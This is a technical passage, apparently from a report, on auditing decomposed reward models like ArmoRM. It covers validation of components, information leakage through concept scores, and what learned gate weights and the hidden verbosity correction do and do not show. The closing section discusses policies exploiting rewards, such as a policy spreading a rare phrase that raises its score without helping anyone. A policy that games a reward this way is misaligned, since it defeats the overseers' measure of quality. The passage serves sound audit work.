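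Disagreement between raters also lowers the correlation a perfect component could reach. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, a perfect component would reach only 0.8, and an observed correlation of 0.4 is corrected to 0.5. The correction makes qualities with noisy ratings easier to compare with the others, but an auditor can't use it to find out what the raters had in mind.

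When suitable pairs are rare, a developer can generate them. *PrefPalette* (2025) says that pairs that differ in one attribute are nearly impossible to find in ordinary text. It uses the large language model Llama 3 405B to rewrite responses with more or less of an attribute, then trains small models to detect the difference. In an audit, people should check the rewrites, because otherwise the test shows only whether a component detects the changes Llama makes when asked for, say, more or less politeness. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) filters pairs by comparing the gap between two responses on one criterion with the gap in their overall quality. This filter excludes pairs that differ mostly in fluency or formatting, and an auditor could use it too.

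### Published results

ArmoRM's download page compares the component scores with human ratings for one response, the list of synonyms for "beautiful". The last row of this table gives the average ratings in HelpSteer, from which the example comes:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 2.78 | 2.86 | 3.48 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
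| HelpSteer average | 2.79 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

The model's scores differ from the human ratings by an average of only 0.44 points, but guessing the average for each quality without reading the response would have given an error of 0.42. One example is almost no evidence of the model's general accuracy, but it shows why an auditor should compare a component's error with that of a simple guess before accepting that the component agrees with people.

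Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used larger samples in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze existing reward models and trained a new linear classifier on each model's hidden state for each of six qualities. One of these models was FsfairX, which supplied ArmoRM's feature extractor. ArmoRM's components are also linear read-outs of that hidden state, so the results give a rough idea of what such components can detect, although the study didn't test ArmoRM's own components.

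When the test had two possible answers, the FsfairX classifiers were right about harmlessness for 83.2% of 1,000 responses. On 1,038 responses for each of the other qualities, they were right 66.0% of the time for helpfulness, 69.8% for correctness, 68.8% for coherence, 90.8% for complexity and 79.5% for verbosity. When the test had three levels of correctness instead of two, their accuracy fell to 44.9%.

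The high figure for complexity is probably misleading. Five other reward models all scored exactly 90.9%, as they would if their classifiers nearly always gave the more common answer. For helpfulness, Huo and colleagues put about 58% of responses in the "helpful" class, so 66.0% is a modest improvement on always guessing "helpful". Some of the errors may come from the raters, because the original HelpSteer had only one rater per response. These results also show only that the classifiers agree with the raters' labels, and a helpfulness classifier that relied on length or tone could achieve the same accuracy.

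Harmlessness did better, but those responses came from a dataset made for safety research, with labels for several levels of harm. Ordinary conversations give people much less to judge. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), people compared pairs of models, and 65% of their comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, or the conversations may not have tested their safety. Validating a safety component therefore requires prompts that are likely to draw unsafe answers. It also requires harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to catch a component that only reacts to alarming words.

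## Can other information pass through a named component?

The claim of completeness can fail even when every component closely matches human ratings. Suppose raters judge two responses equally honest, but the honesty component scores the responses 0.71 and 0.78. If the difference comes from a confident tone, the combining layer can use it to favour confident answers, and the breakdown will list that preference under honesty.

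Most research on this kind of leakage concerns image classifiers, and only some of it uses text.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept network scores a list of named concepts, and a second network predicts the answer from those scores alone. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, the model might first score concepts such as "red plumage" and "pointed beak". *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* points out that ArmoRM learns its component scores in a similar way.

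This design should let a person correct the model. If the concept network misses the red plumage, an expert can change that score to "yes", and the species prediction should improve. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) explains how leakage defeats this. For example, a model might recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score, because that improves its recommendations. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

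Developers can train the two networks in three ways. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, developers train the concept network, freeze it, and then train the second network on the concept network's scores. In joint training, developers train both networks at the same time. ArmoRM's training was sequential and CB-RM's was joint.

### Telling odd from even without any fours or fives

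Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits, with every four and five removed and equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a concept network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the true labels gave no clue to whether a digit was odd or even. A second network that learned to predict odd or even from the two scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

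This was possible because the concept scores were probabilities. Each score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between, say, fours and everything else. Suppose nines tend to get 0.02 for "is a 4" and zeros 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but a rule that classifies any image scoring above 0.01 as an odd digit would separate the nines from the zeros.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction in which the images varied. The two scores therefore carried rough information about the whole image. That direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

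Even meaningless concepts can carry other information. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that recorded only which side of a random plane an image's pixel values fell on. The second network again had to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no concepts | Accuracy with continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
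| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A set of components can therefore predict an outcome well even if none of the names describes what its component measures. If a reward model's 19 components predict human preferences accurately, that is only weak evidence that people's preferences depend on the 19 named qualities.

### When the list leaves something out

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The model had to predict whether at least two of them were positive, but its only concepts were "x is positive" and "y is positive".

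The true values of those two concepts determine the answer when they match, but when they differ, which happens half the time, one can only guess. The best possible accuracy from these values alone is therefore 75%, and the best possible AUC is 0.875. A network given the true values reached exactly those figures. The concept bottleneck model, with both parts trained jointly, reached an AUC of 0.999.

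Its two concept scores still identified their own concepts accurately, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted whether z was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is chance). An auditor who checked only that each score matched its name would have approved both.

### Why training the components first doesn't prevent leakage

Joint training rewards the concept network for leaking information, so Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested training it without reference to the final task. The digit experiment trained the concept network this way, but the network still leaked information. Although its training did not reward encoding whether a digit was odd or even, it also did not reward removing that information, and the second network learned to use it.

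ArmoRM was built in the same order, and other information could leak through its safety component. That component's training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe", so two perfectly safe responses might score 0.7 and 0.9 because one is more polite. If people prefer polite responses, the gate can improve its predictions by giving the safety score more weight, even on prompts where safety isn't at stake.

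Unlike the digit model, ArmoRM uses linear regression, which penalises any departure from the rating. That may reduce leakage but probably doesn't eliminate it. On a toy dataset with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues also used linear outputs and a squared-error penalty, and trained the concept network first. The true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy, and the concept scores with 95.9%. When the scores had to lie between 0 and 1, their accuracy fell to 89.5%.

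None of these experiments tested a reward model, so the conclusion that ArmoRM leaks is an inference from digits and toy data. ArmoRM's gate is also less flexible than the second networks in these experiments, because for a given prompt it can only take a weighted sum of the components, whereas those networks could combine scores in almost any way. Leakage is more plausible if ArmoRM's hidden state clearly represents general likeability, because the gate could then use that information.

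### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept:

leakage = (information the score gives about the answer − information the true concept gives) / total uncertainty about the answer

Negative values count as zero. In the digit experiment, the true concepts gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, so any such information in the scores was leakage. A companion measure compares how much information two concept scores give about each other with how much the true concepts give about each other.

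Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied both measures to text as well as images. These are their results for sorting news articles by topic, using text alone:

| Model | Topic accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.028 |
| CT-CBM, an existing design with joint training | 91.0% | 0.244 |
| f-CBM, with a penalty for leakage | 90.6% | 0.005 |

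News topics are simpler than human preferences, but the table shows that leakage isn't confined to images.

This measure can be misleadingly low. A noisy score might lose as much information about its own concept as it gains from elsewhere, which would make the difference zero. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by measuring how much information the score adds when the true concept is already known.

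A model can also get a low leakage figure by ignoring its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.0017 for ECBM and 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. ECBM's figure is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. SMORM-F, the version of the reward model whose final score doesn't use its attributes, could pass this test for the same reason, even though unnamed information determines its entire score.

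### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the digit experiment and got 67% accuracy with continuous scores and 50.5% with rounded ones. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In an artificial dataset where uncertainty about the concept predicted the answer, rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%.

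Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of that loss by running the concept network many times with random parts switched off and averaging its yes-or-no votes. Accuracy was then 95.2% on the artificial data and still only 50.2% on the digits. Rounding is less reliable with a long list of concepts, since 100 random yes-or-no concepts predicted odd or even with 78.3% accuracy. In a reward model, rounding would also erase differences of degree, so two responses that both count as "helpful" would get the same helpfulness score even if one was much more helpful.

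Some developers instead remove correlations between concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one such method and could still predict each concept from the parts of the model assigned to other concepts. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related, like the two temperature inputs in the example of terms that cancel out. ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same limitation, because a component with no overall rank correlation with verbosity can still contain information about it.

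*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard training objective rewards each score for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A score could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. A true bottleneck also requires that, once the true concept is known, the input provides no further information about the score.

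They approximate this condition by penalising the squared distance between each score and a fixed target, such as +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Two birds with red plumage should then get about the same score for that feature, even if they differ in other ways.

Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some relevant factors off the concept list and measuring how much of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed. On pictures of simple objects, the scores removed 28.1% of it in an ordinary model and none with the strongest penalty. Accuracy at naming the object's shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, which shows how heavily the ordinary model had relied on unnamed information. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty lowered the share of uncertainty removed only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. The researchers acknowledge that removing all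 the unnamed information remains difficult on varied data. Conversations are also varied, so they are more like the photographs than the pictures of simple objects.

Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage during training using the same measure they use to judge the result, so the 0.005 in the table is weaker evidence of low leakage than it appears. The measure also examines concepts one at a time, so it could miss information spread across several. Replacing the predicted concept scores with the true values gives better evidence. On a set of news articles with pictures, f-CBM was the only model that consistently became more accurate as more scores were replaced. CT-CBM became less accurate, which suggests that the corrections had destroyed hidden information it relied on.

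### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. It proposes allowing "benign leakage", in which extra information makes up for the missing concepts but stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes.

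In its main example, models identified bird species from photographs using only 22 of the 112 available concepts. An independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time, while a leaky model, with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concept scores, was right 73.3% of the time. The leaky model's concept scores were about as accurate as the independent model's, and it improved when given correct concept values. It also used the concepts in much the same way. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.45 for two training runs of the independent model.

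This depended on an extra training term that penalises wrong answers when the model has all the true concept values. Without it, the overlap fell to 2.01, and Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections.

The paper also argues that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The bird's species does depend on features missing from the list, but the model's answer, right or wrong, still follows entirely from the named concepts. An auditor checking completeness wants to know what drives the model's score, so a model that uses 500 unnamed numbers clearly fails that check, however useful the numbers are.

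For reward models, the best version of this proposal may be to report the remainder as a separate component. If 0.9 points of a score of 3.7 came from a component called "other", readers would know how much of the score the named components don't explain. ArmoRM's "overall quality" component already does something similar under a vaguer name. However, adding such a component doesn't by itself keep other information out of the named ones. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to their x and y model, but that score didn't reliably pick up z, and the two named scores still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

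How much a list of concepts leaves out depends on the preferences it is used to explain. CB-RM's ten concepts leave nothing out, because its developers computed the preference labels from those concepts. Real people may also care about humour or originality, so we can't tell from CB-RM's results how much other information would pass through its concepts if it were trained on human choices.

### A test for reward models

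*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. An auditor can adapt this definition to a reward model by using human ratings in place of the true concepts.

The auditor needs pairs of responses that people have judged in two ways. One group rates each response on every component, and a separate group chooses the response they prefer. Using separate groups reduces the risk that one overall impression influences both the ratings and the preferences. The auditor then fits two predictors of the preferences, one from the differences in human ratings and one from the differences in the model's component scores. Both predictors should have the same form, such as a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, and the auditor should test them on pairs not used for fitting.

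Suppose there is only one component, helpfulness, and 1,000 test pairs:

| | Pairs | Correct from human ratings | Correct from model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings differ | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Human ratings tie | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 780 (78%) |

The whole gap comes from pairs that people rated as equally helpful. On those pairs, the model's helpfulness score still predicts which response people prefer, perhaps because the score also reflects flattery. The auditor could check whether the more flattering response tends to get the higher score.

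However, imperfect ratings can produce a similar gap without any leakage. Suppose one response in every pair is more helpful, and people prefer it 80% of the time. If a single rater identifies it 75% of the time, that rater's judgments correctly predict people's preference in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs. A model that has learned from thousands of ratings might identify it 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The model predicts preferences nine percentage points better only because it measures helpfulness more accurately than one person does.

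Adding raters helps distinguish these explanations. If raters make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three gives 71% and a vote of five gives 74%, so the gap disappears. A gap caused by flattery should remain after the ratings stop improving. This check is weaker if raters tend to make the same mistakes, since adding more raters wouldn't correct them.

Leakage is also possible when there is no gap, because the model's score may measure helpfulness poorly but predict just as well by also measuring flattery. The auditor should therefore fit a third predictor using both the ratings and the scores. If adding the scores makes predictions more accurate than good ratings from several people do alone, the scores contain information that those ratings don't.

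Another check avoids the problem of noisy ratings by using components that should be irrelevant. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares true and predicted concepts in this way, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model was 0.41 when predicting the gender of celebrities from other facial attributes, and 0.10 when identifying birds. In models that learned their concepts from AI-generated labels, it was between 0.42 and 0.99 on the faces, but at most 0.02 on the birds. So AI labels, which ArmoRM and CB-RM also use, don't always increase leakage.

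An auditor could run a close equivalent of the digit experiment on ArmoRM's code components. They would collect pairs of responses that contain no code and try to predict people's preferences from the code readability and code complexity scores alone. If those scores measured only what their names suggest, the predictions should be right about half the time. Clearly higher accuracy would show that the scores carry other information that the gate could use. The gate puts weight on these components outside programming, as it did for the list of synonyms.

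## What do the learned weights tell an auditor?

For the prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", ArmoRM gives its largest coefficient, 0.199, to code complexity. Anyone who downloads the model can reproduce that number. It is much harder to tell whether code complexity affects how the model ranks responses, for this prompt or in general, and the claim about priorities depends on whether it does.

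### One prompt and all prompts

An auditor can run ArmoRM's gate on a prompt and read all 19 weights exactly, but those weights apply only to that prompt. The credit model's weights never change, so reading them once covers every future applicant. ArmoRM's gate is a neural network that turns prompts into weights, and nobody can read it the way they would read a step function of credit points. Nadaf chose not to fold the gate into a single direction in *reward-lens*, saying that a direction that ignored the prompt "would be misleading".

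An auditor could check the weights by sampling. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 questions about children's medicines at random from a developer's training prompts, and the safety weight is at least 0.2 for every one. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the weight falls below 0.2 on no more than about 0.1% of such prompts. This result doesn't extend to questions in another language, or ones that mention the child's age only in passing, so those need their own samples. Rewording the same question several times would also show how much the weights depend on phrasing.

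The sample should include long conversations. Wang and colleagues define the prompt to include earlier turns, some of which the policy wrote, so a response can change the weights for the next response, though not its own.

The gate reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the released code finds by searching for the last marker that opens an assistant's turn. If a response contained a copy of that marker, the gate would read the hidden state partway through the response instead. This should be rare in training, because the marker begins with the end-of-turn token, where a policy normally stops writing. For text from other sources, removing any copies of the marker from the responses before scoring would prevent the error.

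The other option is to bound the final gap between two responses for any weights the gate could assign. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the final gap is a weighted average of the gaps on the corrected components. In the earlier worked example, A leads B by 0.08 on corrected helpfulness, trails by 0.38 on corrected safety and ties on verbosity, so no gate could put A ahead by more than 0.08 or B ahead by more than 0.38.

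Because the weights are non-negative, a response that is ahead on every corrected component gets the higher reward whatever the weights are. An auditor could collect pairs of safe and dangerous responses and count how often the safe one is ahead on every component. The gate can't cause a wrong ranking in the pairs where it is, so the auditor can concentrate on the rest.

### A large weight can have little effect

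A component's contribution to a comparison is

weight × (A's corrected score − B's corrected score)

For the two prompts in the worked example, this gives:

| Prompt | Component | Weight | A's lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | Helpfulness | 0.90 | +0.08 | +0.072 |
| Cake recipe | Safety | 0.05 | −0.38 | −0.019 |
| Cleaning products | Helpfulness | 0.20 | +0.08 | +0.016 |
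| Cleaning products | Safety | 0.75 | −0.38 | −0.285 |

For the recipe, helpfulness has 18 times the weight of safety but only about four times the effect on the comparison between A and B. If A and B had tied on helpfulness, its weight of 0.90 would have had no effect. Similarly, the weight of 0.199 on code complexity doesn't affect the comparison between two lists of synonyms that get the same code complexity score.

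Charts that show each component's share of a single score can mislead. A component that has a weight of 0.3 and gives nearly every response 0.9 adds 0.27 points to nearly every score. It may have the longest bar on the chart and still change almost no rankings, because it raises nearly all the scores by the same amount.

Over many comparisons, a component's influence depends on its weight and on how much its scores vary. Rescaling all the ratings to run from 0 to 1, as Wang and colleagues did, gives them the same range but not necessarily the same variation. Linear regression also pulls a component's scores towards their average when the hidden state predicts the ratings poorly, so they vary less. Suppose two sets of ratings both have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the regression explains 81% of the variance in one and 36% in the other. The component scores then have standard deviations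 of 0.225 and 0.15. The second component needs 1.5 times the weight to have the same influence, so a high weight may only compensate for scores that vary little.

The problem is worse when the scores have different units. SMORM-M gives half the weight to its preference score and half to its average attribute score, but the scale of a preference score depends largely on arbitrary details of training. On pairs of responses that test helpfulness, Nadaf found an average gap between the two scores of 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. A developer who averaged those two models' scores would almost always get Skywork's ranking. An auditor therefore can't tell from equal weights how much each score affects the ranking without also measuring how much both scores vary.

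Policy training can change the effective weights again if it standardises each component within a group of responses to the same prompt. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to dividing each declared weight by the component's spread on that prompt. In one example, four responses have length rewards between 0.61 and 0.76. Standardising stretches these small differences to the usual spread, so length gets a large weight on that prompt. The format reward has no effect because it is the same for all four responses.

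The influence of each objective also depends on whether the developer normalises the rewards before or after adding them. *APEX* (2026), which concerns image generation, describes the common practice of adding the weighted rewards first and then normalising the total, which gives objectives with a wide spread a disproportionate effect. If two objectives have equal declared weights and spreads of 0.3 and 0.1, the first has three times the influence of the second under this method. They have equal influence if the developer standardises each one before adding. An auditor who has only the declared weights can't tell which method the developer used.

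### Weights that can trade places

Suppose one gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.2, another reverses those weights, and all the other weights match. If any response that leads another by d on helpfulness also leads it by d on correctness, both gates add 0.8d to its lead. They rank every pair the same way, so we can't tell from preference data which gate is right.

Real components match less closely. The table shows how often the two gates would disagree if these two components alone determined the ranking, assuming the leads follow bell curves with equal spread.

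| Correlation between the two leads | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.94 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

The gates disagree only when one response scores higher on helpfulness, the other scores higher on correctness, and neither margin is more than three times the other. When the components are highly correlated, most such pairs are close, and human labellers also find them hard to rank.

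A correlation of 0.94 is realistic, since human ratings of helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have that correlation. The online post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* reports the same correlation between ArmoRM's uncorrected scores for the two qualities on 1,600 responses. It also reports correlations above 0.7 for 25 of the 171 pairs of components. However, the post uses several component names that ArmoRM doesn't have, such as "engagement" and "depth", so its results for individual components need checking.

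This is a milder form of the ambiguity that lets the curves in a risk score cancel each other out. The gate can't give negative weights, so it can't produce large opposing terms, but it can divide a total between similar components almost arbitrarily. An auditor with the preference data can test for this by retraining the gate from several random starting points. Wang and colleagues trained theirs in only 10,000 steps on one graphics processor, using saved hidden states. If the split between helpfulness and correctness changes a lot between runs while accuracy barely changes, the split doesn't reflect a priority. The combined weight of the two may still be stable, and the developer could report that instead.

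*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found a similar overlap while training policies on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Accuracy and clarity pushed the policy in much the same direction, and conciseness pushed it in another. The method adjusted the weights during training, and the weight on accuracy kept growing, which the paper attributes to accuracy being harder to learn. If that is right, an auditor would be wrong to read the final weights as a statement of values, because they reflect how hard each objective was to learn.

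Some developers remove the overlap between rewards before adding them up. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* transforms correlated rewards into uncorrelated ones, which can give length or structure a negative effective weight even though its declared weight is positive. The method still achieved a higher declared total than its rival, but the paper doesn't attribute this to applying the intended weights. With four rewards, most of the gain came from more responses parsing correctly and scoring above zero (0.871 against 0.833).

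Two sets of weights that rank existing responses alike can still train different policies. Suppose a policy finds a style, rare in the preference data, that raises the helpfulness score by 0.3 and lowers the correctness score by 0.3. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness, the style gains 0.12 points. With the weights swapped, it loses 0.12. Because the preference data contained few such responses, it hardly constrained the weights that determine whether the policy adopts the style.

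### The hidden coefficient on verbosity

ArmoRM stores its verbosity correction in a table of numbers called the transformation matrix. For the worked example, with λ of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.2 for safety and 1 for verbosity, the matrix would be:

| | Corrected helpfulness | Corrected safety | Corrected verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw helpfulness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw safety | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw verbosity | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

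Multiplying the bottom row by the recipe weights gives the earlier coefficient on raw verbosity, 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.28. With the weights for the question about cleaning products, the coefficient is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.21. The gate's weight on verbosity is +0.05 in both cases, but it has no effect because corrected verbosity is always zero. The real penalty on raw verbosity varies with the weights on the other components.

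The released model works the same way. The script on Wang and colleagues' download page multiplies the gate's output by the transformation matrix and prints a verbosity coefficient of −0.109 for the synonyms prompt. A softmax can't produce a negative number, so the minus sign must come from the matrix. If the gate's weights sum to one, the gate-weighted average of λ for this prompt must be at least 0.109.

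An auditor should print the matrix, because someone who read only the code would miss the penalty. The model's code creates it as an identity matrix, which would mean no correction, and the real values are in the downloaded parameters. The published formula allows non-zero numbers only on the diagonal and in the verbosity row, so a non-zero number anywhere else would be a correction that the paper doesn't mention.

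Even the developers' diagram blurs the distinction between the gate and the verbosity penalty. It shows a gating layer with coefficients of 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness, 0 for coherence and complexity, and −0.2 for verbosity. Under the formula in Wang and colleagues' paper, the gate can't output a negative coefficient, and its coefficients must add up to one, which 0.8 and 0.6 already exceed. The numbers are only illustrative, but a reader who took them literally would look for the penalty in the wrong part of the model.

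The hidden coefficient matters when somebody edits a response. For example, adding a safety warning might raise the raw safety score by 0.10, lower helpfulness by 0.02 and raise verbosity by 0.05.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | −0.018 | +0.005 | −0.014 | −0.027 |
| Cleaning products | −0.004 | +0.075 | −0.011 | +0.061 |

About half of the loss on the recipe comes from a coefficient that the gate's output doesn't show. The example also shows that the monotonicity guarantee covers little in practice. Raising the safety score alone would never lower the total, but a sentence that raises the safety score usually changes other scores too.

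### Exact sums and causes

In the last step of the calculation, the net coefficients do describe cause and effect. If the helpfulness score rose by 0.1 and nothing else changed, the final score would rise by 0.1 times the coefficient. Inside the feature extractor, the reward still splits exactly into a sum, but the terms no longer predict what a change would do, as Nadaf found by replacing each part's activity (activation patching). The rank correlations behind that finding were:

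| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

ArmoRM's average is almost zero, but it combines one negative result with two weakly positive ones, each from a single pair. On the correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 and the rank correlation was only +0.125, because one extreme part can dominate the ordinary measure. Patching every part takes about 30 minutes per pair, while computing the terms takes ten seconds. Testing 200 pairs in each category would therefore take about 300 hours per model, which is feasible for a well-funded auditor.

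The ArmoRM results also leave out the learned weights, because Nadaf replaced the gate and the verbosity correction with a plain average of the 19 component vectors. One part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category reported for either model. That consistency could easily persuade an auditor that the part drives the score, but in the Skywork helpfulness example, patching it changed almost nothing.

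### What fixed weights would add and cost

A developer could avoid the problem of unseen prompts by using the same weights for every prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by learning one fixed set of weights for ArmoRM's 19 corrected components. The last column shows the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's feature extractor.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gate | Single-score model |
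|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 62.3 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 75.3 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 84.9 | 89.0 | 83.6 |

Replacing ArmoRM's gate with fixed weights lowers its score by 4.1 points overall and by 14.5 on Chat Hard, which contains the trickier conversations, though the fixed weights do better on ordinary chat. ArmoRM beats the single-score model by 5.4 points overall with the gate, but by only 1.3 with fixed weights. On this benchmark, most of the improvement therefore depends on the gate, which is the hardest part of ArmoRM to audit.

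In return, an auditor would have one list of 19 weights that applied to every prompt, so an objection to the list would apply to the whole model. To interpret the list, the auditor would still need the transformation matrix and the spread of each component, and weight could still shift between similar components.

A reader can quickly find such objections to SMORM-L without sampling prompts, because it averages its attribute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the attributes on HelpSteer2's five ratings. If the developer uses those ratings unchanged, verbosity gets a weight of +0.2, the same as correctness, so a wordier response scores higher when everything else is equal. Helpfulness and correctness together get 0.4, although human raters barely distinguish the two.

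Developers could also choose something in between, such as one published set of weights for medical questions, one for programming and one for everything else. An auditor could read three lists, but would also have to check the classifier that sorts the prompts, which might put a question about a medical database in the wrong category. A developer who keeps the gate could still publish the weights it gave to every training prompt, which would make sampling much easier. Publication also carries a risk, since Wang and colleagues warn that malicious actors may exploit their model's interpretability.

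### Whose priorities are they?

The gate learned its weights by predicting which response was preferred in ten preference datasets, so at best the weights describe the trade-offs in those datasets. About a third of the roughly one million pairs come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses. According to Wang and colleagues, developers turn these ratings into pairs by comparing either the overall score or the average of the other four ratings. If they use the average, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness each count for a quarter of the score, without anyone having judged how much honesty should matter relative to helpfulness.

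An auditor could label pairs with a known rule, such as the average of four ratings, train a gate on them, and check whether the learned weights recover the rule. If they don't, weights learned from human labels, where the rule is unknown, are poor evidence of human priorities.

*VRM* (2026) tries to supervise the weights directly. It treats the preferred response's scores as a sign of what the expert valued, standardises them, and converts them into target weights with a softmax. Standardised scores of +1 for helpfulness, 0 for honesty and −1 for harmlessness give targets of 67%, 24% and 9%. This supervision makes the weights match the preferred response's strengths, which may not be why the expert chose it. If the rejected response was just as helpful but much less honest, helpfulness can't explain the choice, yet it still gets the largest target weight.

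The weights are most useful for judging priorities when the auditor converts them into exchange rates. In the earlier example of a parent asking about paracetamol for a baby, the gate gave helpfulness a weight of 0.90 and safety a weight of 0.02. A fall from 1 to 0 on corrected safety therefore lowers a response's score by 0.02, and a gain of about 0.022 on corrected helpfulness offsets it. A paediatrician can reject that exchange rate without knowing anything about neural networks.

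The paediatrician should also see how the model scores a correct dose and a dangerous one. If the dangerous dose scores 0.3 lower on corrected helpfulness, that alone reduces its reward by 0.27 points, and the low safety weight may do little harm on this prompt. If it scores no lower on helpfulness, its reward is at most 0.02 points below the correct dose's, and a slightly friendlier tone could outweigh that difference.

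## Do visible components stop a policy from exploiting the reward?

Tests of component names, leakage and weights all use responses that existed before anyone trained a policy on the score. Training produces new responses and reinforces those that score well, including any that do so by mistake. A component's scores can therefore match people's judgments of ordinary responses but be wrong on the new ones.

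Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 1 point to the score without helping anyone. A validation sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no such response, so the phrase would probably not affect the component's measured agreement with people. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. If responses otherwise score alike, the phrase appears in about 69% of that policy's responses.

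Credit applicants can also try to raise their scores, but they have less opportunity than a policy does. An applicant can pay off a card before applying but can't add ten years to the age of an account, and somebody else keeps the records, whereas a policy writes the whole response that the reward model scores. Some of what raises a credit score, such as paying on time, also makes default less likely. Each applicant sees only a few decisions, while a policy gets a score for every attempt. One training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which mainly concerns medical advice, has 153,600 scored attempts (300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt).

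### Written criteria and a learned grader

Rubric rewards are the clearest test of whether visible components prevent exploitation, because anyone can read the criteria and weights, and only the grading is learned. In the usual version, a language model marks each criterion as met or not met:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

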